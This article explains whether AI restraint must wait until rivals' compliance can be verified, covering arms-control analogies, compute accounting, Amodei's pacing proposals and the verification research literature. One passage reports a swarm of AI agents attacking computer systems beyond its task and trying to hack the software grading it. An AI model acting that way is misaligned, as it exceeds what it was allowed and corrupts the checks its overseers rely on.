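# Verifying rivals' compliance as a precondition for restraint in AI development

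## What restraint and verification mean in AI development

In AI policy, restraint means holding back from developing or using a capability that one could pursue, whether by slowing, capping or stopping the work. Many of the governments and companies concerned with frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, make their own restraint conditional on being able to check that their rivals are also holding back. This checking is called verification, a term borrowed from nuclear arms control. The condition matters most between the United States and China, and between the companies that compete at the frontier.

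How reasonable it is to make restraint conditional on verification depends a good deal on what outsiders can see of AI development, so this section starts with how developers build a model.

### How developers build a frontier model

A model is a very large network of simple calculating units. Training sets the strength of each connection between units, and the numbers that record these strengths are the model's weights. The developer first gathers and cleans an enormous collection of text, images and other material. The model then goes through pre-training, a computation (or "training run") in which it processes billions or trillions of examples while software adjusts the weights to reduce the model's errors. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, pre-training takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of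 thousands of specialised chips in data centres that the developer owns or rents.

Post-training then fits the model for particular work or discourages unwanted answers through further rounds of training, which usually take less computation and more human labour than the initial training. Next, the developer connects the model to other software, such as a chat window or web access, and deploys it, either to customers or only within the company. Each answer takes some additional computation. The finished weights are a file, so anyone with a copy and the necessary chips can run the model.

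The word "compute" covers both the amount of calculation and the chips that supply it. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 operations (a one with 26 zeros) in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. Calculation on that scale is hard to hide. The largest models cost hundreds of millions of dollars and need correspondingly large amounts of energy and physical space, according to *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025). The chips also come through a narrow supply chain, which Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider easier to monitor than the data centres that use the chips.

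Data, code and weights take up almost no physical space. Satellite photographs can show a data centre, but not whether its chips are training a new model, answering customers' questions or doing something unrelated to AI. Later steps in development can also be very cheap. Harack and colleagues estimate that someone who downloads an open model can make small changes to it on consumer hardware for thousands of dollars.

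Someone who monitors only the largest sites will see the most expensive step in AI development but may miss a fair amount of the rest, because of two trends. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, since January 2025 more of the improvement in models has come from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, and less from size alone. Training runs also no longer have to take place in one building, and Google has already trained a Gemini model across several data centres.

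### Restraint, compliance and verification

A company that delays a release on its own judgement is exercising restraint, which requires no agreement and no outside check. Compliance means acting as an agreed rule requires, and verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether another party complies. Harack and colleagues call the party under examination the Prover and the examining party the Verifier, and in a mutual agreement each state plays both roles. They leave out agreements that concern only beliefs or intentions. A pledge to develop AI responsibly has no observable content to check, unlike a pledge to keep a training run under a certain size.

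Verification is meant to detect violations, deter parties from attempting them, and give parties that comply a regular way to show it. The last purpose matters because a state's restraint does little to reassure its rival if the state can't prove it.

Verification differs from trust, though the two are often mentioned together, as in Ronald Reagan's "trust, but verify". Scher and Thiergart contrast agreements whose compliance others can verify with "trust-backed" agreements, where each side relies on the other's goodwill. Verification is supposed to work when goodwill is missing. Harack and colleagues design verification for a state that wants to demonstrate its compliance while also looking for ways around the checks, which is probably the realistic case.

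The line between verification and enforcement is less settled. The Congressional Research Service, in *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011), counts the response to violations as one of five components of a verification regime. The treaty text defines compliance, monitoring systems collect data, and analysts use the data to work out what the other side is doing. Political leaders then evaluate the analysis and, if they conclude that a violation has occurred, decide how to respond, from complaining privately to leaving the treaty. Writers on AI mostly exclude the response from verification. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, limits verification to detecting violators and treats penalising or stopping them as a separate task. Nuclear safeguards work in roughly that way. The International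 Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks whether states are diverting nuclear material to weapons and refers apparent violations to governments, chiefly through the UN Security Council. Under either definition, a state may detect a violation and still be unable to do anything about it.

The evaluation step is also political. Treaty wording is sometimes unclear and the evidence nearly always has gaps, so somebody has to judge whether an ambiguous activity matters. Better sensors reduce the need for judgement but don't eliminate it.

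General openness is different from verification. If a company publishes its safety tests, or two governments exchange visits and reports, a rival may feel somewhat reassured. Diplomats call such steps confidence-building measures. They can support verification, but they do not establish whether anyone is keeping a particular rule. Verification can require only quite narrow disclosure. In AI, the hope is that a developer could prove that a model meets a rule without handing over its weights or code. Where the proof requires access that a rival could exploit, the parties face what the literature calls the transparency-security trade-off.

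### Three sources of evidence, and New START

Arms control draws on three sources of evidence: the parties' declarations about their own forces, inspections of sites on the other side's territory, and national technical means, which are each state's own tools for watching from outside, such as satellites, radar and signals interception. Inspections happen only where a treaty provides for them, but states use national technical means with or without a treaty. The 1963 ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere relied on national technical means alone.

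The New Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (New START) between the United States and Russia combined all three from 2011. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* lists its limits for each side as 1,550 deployed strategic nuclear warheads, 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers, and 800 missile launchers and bombers, whether deployed or not. For missiles, the parties counted the actual re-entry vehicles, the casings that each carry one warhead back through the atmosphere. Every bomber counted as one warhead, although it could carry 16 to 20. The bomber rule was arbitrary because neither side normally kept nuclear weapons loaded on its bombers, so inspectors would have found nothing to count.

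Under the New START treaty, the United States and Russia gave each other lists of how many warheads sat on each missile. An inspection team could then arrive at short notice, pick one missile and count its warheads. The hosts could cover the re-entry vehicles so that inspectors could count them without learning their design. Each side could carry out 18 inspections a year, ten at bases with deployed weapons and eight at facilities holding only non-deployed systems. Missiles and bombers carried unique identifiers, and Russia had to give 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuelled missile left its factory at Votkinsk, so American analysts knew when to look. According to the Congressional Research Service, the two countries exchanged more than 1,700 notifications in the first 11 months, and the United States carried out 16 inspections and Russia 17.

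New START's decline gives some idea of how much each source of information contributed to verification. The United States and Russia halted inspections during the COVID-19 pandemic. Russia then refused to resume them and in February 2023 suspended its participation in the treaty, while promising to respect the numerical limits. According to *The End of New START*, a fact sheet from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, the US State Department never detected a Russian breakout, but it reported three years in a row that it could not confirm compliance with the warhead limit without inspections. The Deep Cuts Commission (2023), an expert group on arms control, had expected that each side could probably keep counting the other's missiles, launchers and bombers from outside with fairly high confidence, but that confidence about the warheads would fade.

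A data centre is large and visible, like a missile silo, but the computation inside is hidden, like the number of warheads under a nose cone. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's work therefore suggests START-style visits in which inspectors would count chips, check them for tampering and install cameras. The analogy is imperfect because a warhead count stays meaningful while the missile is in place, whereas the same chips can run a permitted job in the morning and a forbidden one at night.

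New START expired on 5 February 2026. Liang (2026) reported in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* that Washington had not formally answered a Russian offer to keep to the treaty's central limits for another year. The US government wanted a new treaty and an answer to China's nuclear growth, but China declined to join disarmament negotiations "at this stage". The leaders of all three countries met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. There were still no negotiations on limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026).

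### Proving that something did not happen

Suppose a developer declares a training run and states that it stayed under an agreed limit. To check this positive claim, the Verifier can examine the specific chips used, the dates of the run and the model it produced. An honest developer can help, for example by opening its records or letting the Verifier repeat part of the calculation. If the developer also claims that it carried out no other large run anywhere, this negative claim covers every place where such a run might have occurred, including places the Verifier has never heard of, and the developer has no object to show as evidence.

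Finding no violations is evidence of compliance only to the extent that the search could have detected them. The IAEA faced this problem when it checked whether South Africa and North Korea had declared all their nuclear material. South Africa cooperated through a long and difficult process that ended successfully. North Korea cooperated at first but did so less as problems surfaced, and inspectors could not conclude whether its initial report was complete. According to the IAEA, assurance that a declaration is complete comes from being able to detect undeclared material and activities.

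Baker and colleagues build a four-part scheme on this distinction. The Verifier needs to know that the Prover has described its declared computing accurately, that the declared work meets the rule, that known data centres are doing no undeclared work, and that there are no hidden data centres or scattered stocks of chips large enough to matter. Because a cheat will exploit the weakest of these four points, the chance of catching a violation is roughly the chance of catching it there.

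Compute accounting is a way to check that no forbidden run took place on known chips, by subtracting the chip-hours confirmed as permitted work from the total the chips could supply. Scher and Thiergart describe the method, and *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes building it into devices attached to the chips. Suppose 10,000 chips run for 90 days, supplying 21.6 million chip-hours, and a forbidden run needs 5 million. If the Verifier can confirm that 20 million went on permitted work, the remaining 1.6 million are too few for the forbidden run to have taken place on those chips in that period. If the Verifier can confirm only 15 million, the remaining 6.6 million are enough, so the run cannot be ruled out.

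The sum does not include chips that the Verifier does not know about. Scher and Thiergart would therefore track chips from the factory onwards rather than search for secret data centres, partly because many small sites can now operate together as one large one.

### Which rivals, and which rules

The rivals may be states or companies. In an agreement between states, the government is the Prover and has to answer for the companies on its territory. Between companies in one country, a national regulator can check compliance, using powers of compulsion that no state has over another. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that governments may decline to bind their own companies until they can see rival governments doing the same. Some companies that call for a slowdown attach much the same condition. If a violation turns up in a rented data centre, it may be hard to tell whether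 the customer or the owner was responsible, and whether the government was behind it.

What the Verifier has to establish depends heavily on the rule. A ban on certain uses, such as a limit on frontier models specialised for military purposes, concerns what happens after training, and Baker and colleagues warn that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow military applications. If a rule requires tests before release, the Verifier has to check that customers later receive the same model that passed. A cap on compute requires counting operations, which is fairly concrete if the Verifier knows which computations to add together. Limits on speed would let development continue at an agreed rate. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* uses the word "pace" for this and applies it to automated AI development. A full halt would forbid further frontier development for a time or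 until some condition is met, so the Verifier would have to show almost entirely that prohibited work is not happening.

Following a rule does not guarantee that the rule achieves its purpose. Baker and colleagues stress that a verifier could confirm beyond reasonable doubt that a model stayed under a compute cap and still not know whether the model is safe.

People who share these definitions disagree about whether restraint must wait for verification and whether verification can work. Some hold that restraint must wait, because a party that holds back without verification may let a less restrained rival take the lead. Others hold that governments and engineers can build verification good enough to rely on, given a few years of serious effort. Sceptics expect that verification of AI would fail against a determined cheat or expose the secrets it is meant to protect. A fourth group argues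 that some restraint is worth undertaking whatever a rival does, and so need not wait.

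## The view that restraint must wait for verification

When a cautious developer stops work, its rivals can carry on. Suppose three companies are within a few months of one another and the most careful one halts to study its models. The other two reach the next level of capability about when they would have anyway, and the companies less inclined to stop now lead the field. If most of the danger comes from the least careful company able to build such a system, the halt has barely reduced it. The halt may even have made things worse, because the careful company has lost revenue, staff and the chance to study the newest models, and probably some influence over the others.

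A state that holds back while its rivals continue also risks falling behind militarily. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, makes this argument in a passage that *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes and criticises. He expects projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party to run the risks that American companies are trying to prevent, such as losing control of their systems. If those projects avoided such failures, he thinks they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

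A promise from China to pause would not be enough, because a state gains more by breaking such a promise when more of the others keep it. A state that secretly trained models through a two-year pause could end it with a two-year lead. A pause is therefore safe only if everyone able to build frontier AI joins it and can see that the others have joined.

The argument allows some restraint without verification. Amodei holds that American companies can slow down, but only by as much as their lead over Chinese projects. With a lead of nine months, they could spend six on safety work and still be three months ahead. But they would need to know how far behind the rival is, which is much the same information that verification would supply. The lead can also shrink without warning if someone steals a model's weights or uses its outputs to train a weaker model, a method called distillation.

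Bauschard accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he doubts that a "lead" in AI has a clear meaning. One country might have the best model for mathematics while the other uses AI in more factories and vehicles. Drones also need minerals, engineers and production lines, which a higher benchmark score doesn't provide. He thinks the claim that a better model leads to military domination has been asserted more than shown. If a lead in models turns into military power only slowly, a state can tolerate more doubt about its rival's compliance before its own restraint becomes dangerous.

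### How Anthropic's position developed

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei saw almost no prospect of an agreed halt. He argued that authoritarian states would keep developing AI if democracies stopped, and that nobody could persuade them to stop. He preferred to deny them advanced chips, which would give democracies some extra time to build more carefully.

In June, Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, about AI systems that help develop their successors. Gordon Goldstein's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations that month, described the company as urging its rivals towards an unprecedented AI arms control regime. Goldstein thought such an effort might be imperative and hard to achieve.

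The subject reached a much larger public in September. On the 8th, Jacob Coxon, who had done pre-training research at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced his resignation in a post that accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives". The post drew 172 million views, according to *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026). Four days later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei called on the industry to slow the rate at which it makes models more capable.

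Amodei gives two reasons for changing his mind. First, he writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer because AI systems are doing more of the work of building the next generation, a process called recursive self-improvement. Second, he was alarmed by an incident involving OpenAI and the company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the software grading their performance. The damage was small, but Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

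He thought a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones, but he believes an extra year or two of work on current models could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei's plan has three steps, and only the last depends on China. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators access like an employee's. Anthropic committed to this immediately, regardless of what other companies did. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes it difficult for competitors to coordinate. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones where they can, while "taking seriously the challenges of verifying compliance". Amodei orders the possible agreements from narrow bans up to a speed limit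 on self-improvement, and he is fairly hopeful about the narrowest. Shultz (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* that Amodei told CBS News the United States and China could probably sign a treaty against using AI to make biological weapons.

The order of the ladder makes sense because a state could gain more by cheating on the higher rungs. Secretly breaking a ban on AI-designed pathogens would give a state a weapon it has good reason not to want, while secretly breaking a limit on how fast AI improves itself might give it the lead in everything else. The higher rungs, which would do the most to slow AI down, therefore need much better verification than the lower ones.

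Amodei distinguishes pacing AI development from halting it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, he called stopping or pausing development "both infeasible and undesirable" and instead proposed American legislation that would not have to wait for China. It would include compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a pacing requirement and a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI would build its own successors with no human involvement. Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait, at first perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones.

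Six days later, on 6 December, Amodei went further. He wrote on X that the industry should pause "if there was a truly global, verifiable pause that included China". The News International's *Anthropic CEO's global AI pause proposal draws response from China* (2026) has the fullest text of the post. Amodei thought such a pause was very unlikely, and even less likely to last long, but worth trying. He also opposed any pause by the United States alone.

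The two statements are hard to reconcile. In November Amodei gave three reasons against a pause: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the technology has great benefits, and he believes developers can build it safely. A verified global pause would resolve the worry about authoritarian states but still delay the benefits. Either he gave more weight to the risks in December than in November, or concern about China had been his decisive reason all along.

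He thinks other pressures are more likely than this condition to slow AI in practice. According to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026), a Reuters report, he thinks it more realistic that democracies will hold China back through export controls and better security, while China limits its own development because AI threatens the Communist Party's rule. That kind of slowdown would rest on pressure and self-interest, so it would need no treaty or inspectors, but each side would still have to guess what the other was doing.

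### Support and resistance

The heads of rival companies endorsed the September essay within hours. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also develops AI, all wrote on social media that they agreed on the need for a slower pace (Isaac, 2026, *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*). *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026) also lists Microsoft's Satya Nadella among the endorsers. Two days before the essay appeared, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells most AI chips, had opposed slowing down.

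These endorsements commit the executives to little, since each can favour a slower industry and still decline to be the first to slow down, which is the position the condition describes. According to oliviahelens's *biosecurity state capacity*, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a more definite request, a letter calling on the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination. The public also seems to support a slower pace. In an AP-NORC poll cited in josefely's *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (2026), 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly.

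The White House was much less receptive. President Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns about AI, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown, in call echoed by rivals*. The News International reports that by December he had rejected calls for a pause, arguing that restrictions would give China an edge. But his administration has not opposed every part of Amodei's programme. Amodei notes in Part 2 that a White House accord on superintelligence advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators, and that the United States and China have set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

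Trump and Amodei both think China gains if America alone slows down. Trump concludes that America should not slow down. Amodei concludes that it should slow down only as much as its lead allows and look for a way to get China to join. The choice between these conclusions also depends on how dangerous one thinks the technology is and whether verification seems achievable enough to be worth the effort.

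China's foreign ministry replied to Amodei's post on 8 December. Its spokeswoman, Mao Ning, called for "genuine multilateralism" and a global framework that keeps AI "safe, reliable and under control". In the remarks The News International quotes, she took no position on a pause or how to verify one.

### Clauses that depend on rivals

Before Amodei's essays, some companies had written a version of the condition into their safety policies, which set out the safeguards they will adopt as their models become more dangerous.

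Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also commits to keeping its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

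Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has moved in the same direction. A footnote in the October 2024 version allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if a rival reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protection, on the reasoning that Anthropic would then add little to the existing risk. Version 3, from February 2026, gave this idea more weight. Anthropic now separates the measures it will take whatever others do from the stronger measures it thinks the whole industry should adopt, and it no longer promises to halt on its own whenever its safeguards fall behind.

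These clauses and Amodei's condition for a pause have opposite effects when nobody knows what a rival is doing. OpenAI's clause keeps its safeguards in place until there is evidence that a rival lacks them, whereas Amodei's condition lets everyone continue development until there is evidence that the rival has stopped. Missing safeguards are also easier to detect, because a release is public and competitors can test the released model, while a decision to stop training leaves much less to examine.

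The footnote's reasoning also has a weakness when several companies follow it. Each may relax its safeguards because it correctly judges that it would add little to a risk the others are already taking, but the total risk still grows. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the offender limits this somewhat, but the minimum it sets drops whenever a less careful competitor appears.

### Whether the condition is an excuse

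Anthropic earns money while restraint waits for verification. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race when it called for a slowdown. It had made a profit in two consecutive quarters and was preparing to sell shares to the public on the basis of a possible $30 trillion market. It went ahead with the sale on 19 November. Karpf is willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine, but asks why the industry should be trusted to police itself.

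Nobody has been given the job of making verification possible. An AI company has no power to inspect Chinese data centres, so the work falls to governments. The American president does not want a pause, and the Chinese government speaks of broad consensus among many countries, which usually takes years to reach. Somebody would have to pay for the research, negotiate access and decide when the evidence was good enough. Until somebody does, every party can regret the lack of verification and continue as before. Amodei himself has little confidence that governments will act quickly. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compares political institutions faced with AI to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello.

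Shultz adds that Amodei's other proposals make the condition harder to meet. Amodei wants the United States to stop selling AI chips and chip-making equipment to China, to crack down on unauthorised distillation and to tighten security at its own companies. Shultz objects that these measures antagonise the country whose cooperation matters most, and that Amodei offers no evidence for his suggestion that people in China are unconcerned about losing control of AI. Bauschard warns that if Beijing believed American companies were about to gain a decisive and lasting advantage, it might act against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort first.

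The export controls can reasonably be defended on the grounds that they lengthen the American lead, which lets American companies slow down more without any agreement. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) is quite critical of Amodei but agrees with him that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Still, the controls probably gain time but reduce willingness to negotiate, and nobody has measured by how much.

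A more basic disagreement is over how much time safety requires. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026), writing for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argues that making the risk very small requires many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead. If he is right, slowing down within the lead is not enough, and safety depends on an agreement with China. He notes that Amodei mentions international coordination only sparingly in Part 2. Lifland would reverse the order and have the United States pause AI research first, partly to show China that it is serious, and negotiate afterwards.

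If Amodei is right that a year or two would do a great deal of good, the lead may provide much of the time needed, and the lack of an agreement is less of an excuse. So the charge is strongest against someone who believes that the danger is grave and that only a long, worldwide pause would deal with it, but does little to bring one about.

Anthropic has taken steps that a company merely looking for an excuse would have little reason to take. In April, according to Goldstein, it withheld Mythos Preview, a model that could find more than ten thousand vulnerabilities in software believed to be highly secure. It has begun working with embedded evaluators. On 30 November it announced two measures that slow its own development while its rivals remain free to continue theirs.

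### Anthropic's delay and waiting period

Anthropic has moved the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January, a delay of six weeks or more, so that it can work on security first. The dates come from Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026), which quotes TechCrunch. The company will also wait 14 days before using a new model to help build that model's successors. It describes this wait as an experiment.

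Lifland used his group's model of AI progress to estimate the effects of these measures. Because Anthropic's research continues during the six-week delay, that delay would postpone the arrival of dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this figure is slightly too low. If the company kept to the 14-day wait throughout the period when AI is rapidly speeding up its own development, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. The legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends would delay the automation of AI research by about two months and that of white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. That estimate generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. All of these figures are medians of very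 wide ranges.

The measures are real but small. They would use up only part of any plausible American lead, so Anthropic could take them without departing from Amodei's view that restraint beyond the lead must wait for verification. Taking them shows that he is willing to use some of the lead, but it leaves open whether he would accept a larger sacrifice if rivals' compliance could be verified.

An outsider would find it hard to confirm either measure. To check the delay, they would need to know when the training run would otherwise have begun, and only Anthropic knows its schedule. A delay caused by a late delivery of chips would look the same from outside. They would also have to show that no equivalent run was under way between November and January, and a negative like this is very hard to prove. Satellite photographs would not help, since Anthropic's data centres stay busy in any case.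 A later release date would be weak evidence, because companies postpone releases for many reasons.

The 14-day wait is even harder to check, because it concerns what employees and software do with a model inside the company. The rule needs a starting point, which might be the end of pre-training, the end of post-training or the first internal use. It also needs a definition of "helping to build" a successor. Amodei describes a spectrum from writing code that filters data to designing a new model without human involvement. A company could evade the rule by working with a slightly earlier version of the model and saying that the new one was still waiting. Access records would reveal much of this, but Anthropic keeps those records.

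Published reports don't fill the gap. Anthropic's run to hundreds of pages, but *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes Amodei's admission that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". He therefore argues for embedded evaluators, whom he considers the key to making any pacing commitment verifiable. Evaluators with access to Anthropic's schedules, computing records and staff could probably confirm the delay. They could also confirm the 14-day wait once the company had defined it precisely.

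An American regulator, or even OpenAI, might accept the word of evaluators whom an American company had invited in, but officials in Beijing would give it less weight. Washington would hardly accept a Chinese company's pause on the word of evaluators that company had chosen. For a pause between the two countries, each government would need evidence it could test for itself.

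## The view that good enough verification can be built

Many researchers who work on verification think the United States and China could give each other such evidence. They want the risk of exposure to be high enough that cheating isn't worthwhile, though they don't expect to make it impossible.

The case starts with hardware, since frontier AI needs large numbers of scarce, power-hungry chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) shows how few companies make them. ASML alone makes the machines that print the most advanced circuits, TSMC makes almost all the advanced processors, and three firms make the high-speed memory that AI chips need. Inspectors at those factories could count new chips and follow them to their data centres. Harack and colleagues think it is easier to put verifiable controls on compute than on data or algorithms, because chips in a data centre are physical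 objects that inspectors can watch and attach equipment to.

### Several imperfect checks

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of checks. One uses security features built into AI chips to log what the chips do. Two more use devices attached from outside. Network taps intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors measure things like power use, so that a verifier can compare both with the declared work. The last three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and each state's own intelligence work. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the United Nations' Scientific Advisory Board, describes a similar mix of software records, hardware and whistleblower protection, and warns that companies' own reports can't replace outside oversight.

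Baker and colleagues think each of the six layers, if fully built, could verify compliance on its own for work that uses thousands of chips over several months. They want all six because each has different weaknesses. A chip's own logs could be the most precise evidence, but they are unreliable if the manufacturer has planted a back door. Engineers could fit taps and sensors to chips already in use, though a clever cheat might feed them plausible data. Whistleblowing requires no technology and might reveal a hidden site, but only if someone who knows about the site is willing to talk. To get past all six, a cheat would have to forge the logs, make the network traffic and power readings agree with the forgery, and keep every engineer quiet.

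If each of the six layers had only a 30% chance of catching a particular violation and the layers were independent, together they would catch it about 88% of the time. Baker and colleagues call the layers "largely independent", but a government that controls the building, the staff and the police could weaken several at once. In the worst case, where the layers all succeed or fail together, the chance of catching the violation would still be 30%.

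*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a 2026 working draft, applies to AI a precise version of the "likely to be caught" standard from cryptography. A party that wants to stay hidden will not cheat if the chance of detection, multiplied by the loss from being caught, exceeds the expected gain. The verifier needs to catch such a party only once. If a forbidden project consists of 100 separate jobs and the verifier examines a random 5% of all jobs, it has only about a 0.6% chance of missing all 100.

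This works only if the verifier can recognise a forbidden job and the penalty for being caught is large enough to deter cheating. A government that expects AI to bring it lasting dominance may think no penalty is large enough. The working draft also points out that a failed check might mean cheating or just a hardware fault. The checks deter less if a cheat can plausibly blame the equipment, but the agreement will soon collapse if the verifier treats every fault as a violation. The draft therefore calls for tests to find the common false alarms, and for an agreed procedure for establishing whether the cause was error or malice.

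In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) builds a formal model of a pause and finds that two countries can sustain one as long as each gains at least as much from it as it would have to spend on enough monitoring to deter cheating. This condition gets harder to meet as compute grows, because a secret project needs less time to reach the frozen frontier, leaving the other side less time to respond. In one worked example, cooperation can last through month 18.9.

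Scher and Thiergart want verification to make violations many times more expensive, for example by making a forbidden training run take more than 100 times as long, even when a state spends billions of dollars on evasion. They think measures that fall short of this target are still useful in combination.

### How soon it could work

Harack and colleagues deliberately choose assumptions that make verification harder. They assume that developers will be able to spread training across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, and that better algorithms may get far more capability out of the same compute. They also assume that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that treaties might have to cover that work too.

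Even so, they find that states could verify many agreements without speculative technology. Given serious effort, rules on developing and using AI in data centres could become verifiable within a few years. Detailed rules for mobile devices such as weapons would remain very difficult to verify, partly because armies will not want those devices examined. They also find that research and policy work done now would make later verification cheaper and less of a security risk. They rate some example agreements as follows.

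| Example agreement | Verifiable today? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, if the sender tolerates the risk of misuse | The same |
| Share AI chips | Yes, if the sender tolerates the risk of misuse | The same |
| Pool resources for a joint goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to computing emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate what data centres compute | No | Yes |
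| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

The agreements that states could verify today involve sharing and would let every party keep developing AI. A slowdown would need rules on what data centres compute, and Harack and colleagues judge that states cannot yet verify compliance with such rules. Their optimism about present agreements is therefore of little use to a government that wants verification before it restrains its own AI development.

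They think the quickest route is to put new devices next to the AI chips, which might take as little as several months of focused work to design, build and install. Such devices can be simple enough for both sides to inspect or even manufacture together. New functions inside the AI chips would take years to spread, and neither side could easily prove that the chips contained nothing else, because fully examining a finished advanced chip destroys it. Harack and colleagues' main schemes also depend on a neutral data centre, which the parties would build and guard together so that software could check secret records without showing them to anyone. They ask researchers for a roadmap to such a facility, so it is probably not close to being built.

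In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated how soon verification methods could be ready for three policy goals. To locate AI chips, inspectors could begin START-style visits to data centres immediately if governments let them in. They thought secure chips that report their own location were at least two years away. A security device fitted beside existing chips might take one to two years to develop and another year to produce and install.

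Their second goal, showing that known chips are not being used for a large training run, looks harder because the more thorough methods need computers that both sides trust. The third is to show that a test examined the genuine model. Confidential computing lets two parties run agreed code without seeing each other's data. It could help with this third goal, but current chips may not withstand attack by a capable state, and the tests are still immature. Scher and Thiergart conclude that the vast majority of the methods they survey need years of research before they can be used. They remain hopeful because physical access can often substitute for missing technology.

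These estimates tend to slip. A 2024 study put secure on-chip controls two to five years away, assuming an adversary that would face serious consequences if caught. More than a year later, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, knew of no significant progress and thought the best estimate was still two to five years. An estimate of how long the work takes is a poor guide to when it will be finished if hardly anyone is doing it.

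### Whether inspectors could start now

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues that a slowdown could be verified without waiting for new devices. It proposes whole-lab inspection, in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's frontier companies. They could walk around the data centres, question employees, and have read-only access to internal messages, code and records of computing jobs. The companies already keep most of these records for their own purposes, and AI systems could search them for signs of a violation.

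Inspectors with that much access could check compliance with rules that are hard to express as numbers. They could look at the jobs using the most compute to see whether AI systems were doing research on their own successors, or examine post-training data to see which abilities it was meant to improve. According to AI Frontiers, this could support a slowdown for many years while engineers developed less intrusive methods.

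Baker and colleagues are more cautious. They agree that interviews and whistleblower programmes could provide some assurance with little preparation, but they call the effectiveness of these methods unclear because it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal or practised at lying they are. They also estimate that a determined state could probably get around both on-chip and off-chip checks until research makes substantial progress. The working draft on low-trust verification is more ambitious. Its design requirements call for a system of existing components that engineers could install within weeks or months, for less than a tenth of the cost of the monitored hardware. The author published the draft to find out what is wrong with it.

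Much of this disagreement is about secrecy. Harack and colleagues call a rule verifiable only if states could check it without exposing their secrets, including military ones. AI Frontiers drops that requirement, arguing that rival states can already steal most of what AI companies know. A government that accepted this argument could begin inspections quickly, but one that hopes, as Amodei does, to protect its companies' lead through better security has good reason to refuse them.

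Sources also disagree about whether verifiers could detect projects hidden outside the inspected companies. According to AI Frontiers, chip makers' sales records, satellite images and electricity data should expose any large hidden project. Koopmanschap and Barten, who compare eight proposals for international agreements, think that as dangerous projects come to need less compute, finding hidden chips will be the first part of verification to fail. They also find that the proposals focus more on monitoring known chips than on finding unknown ones.

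### A draft treaty

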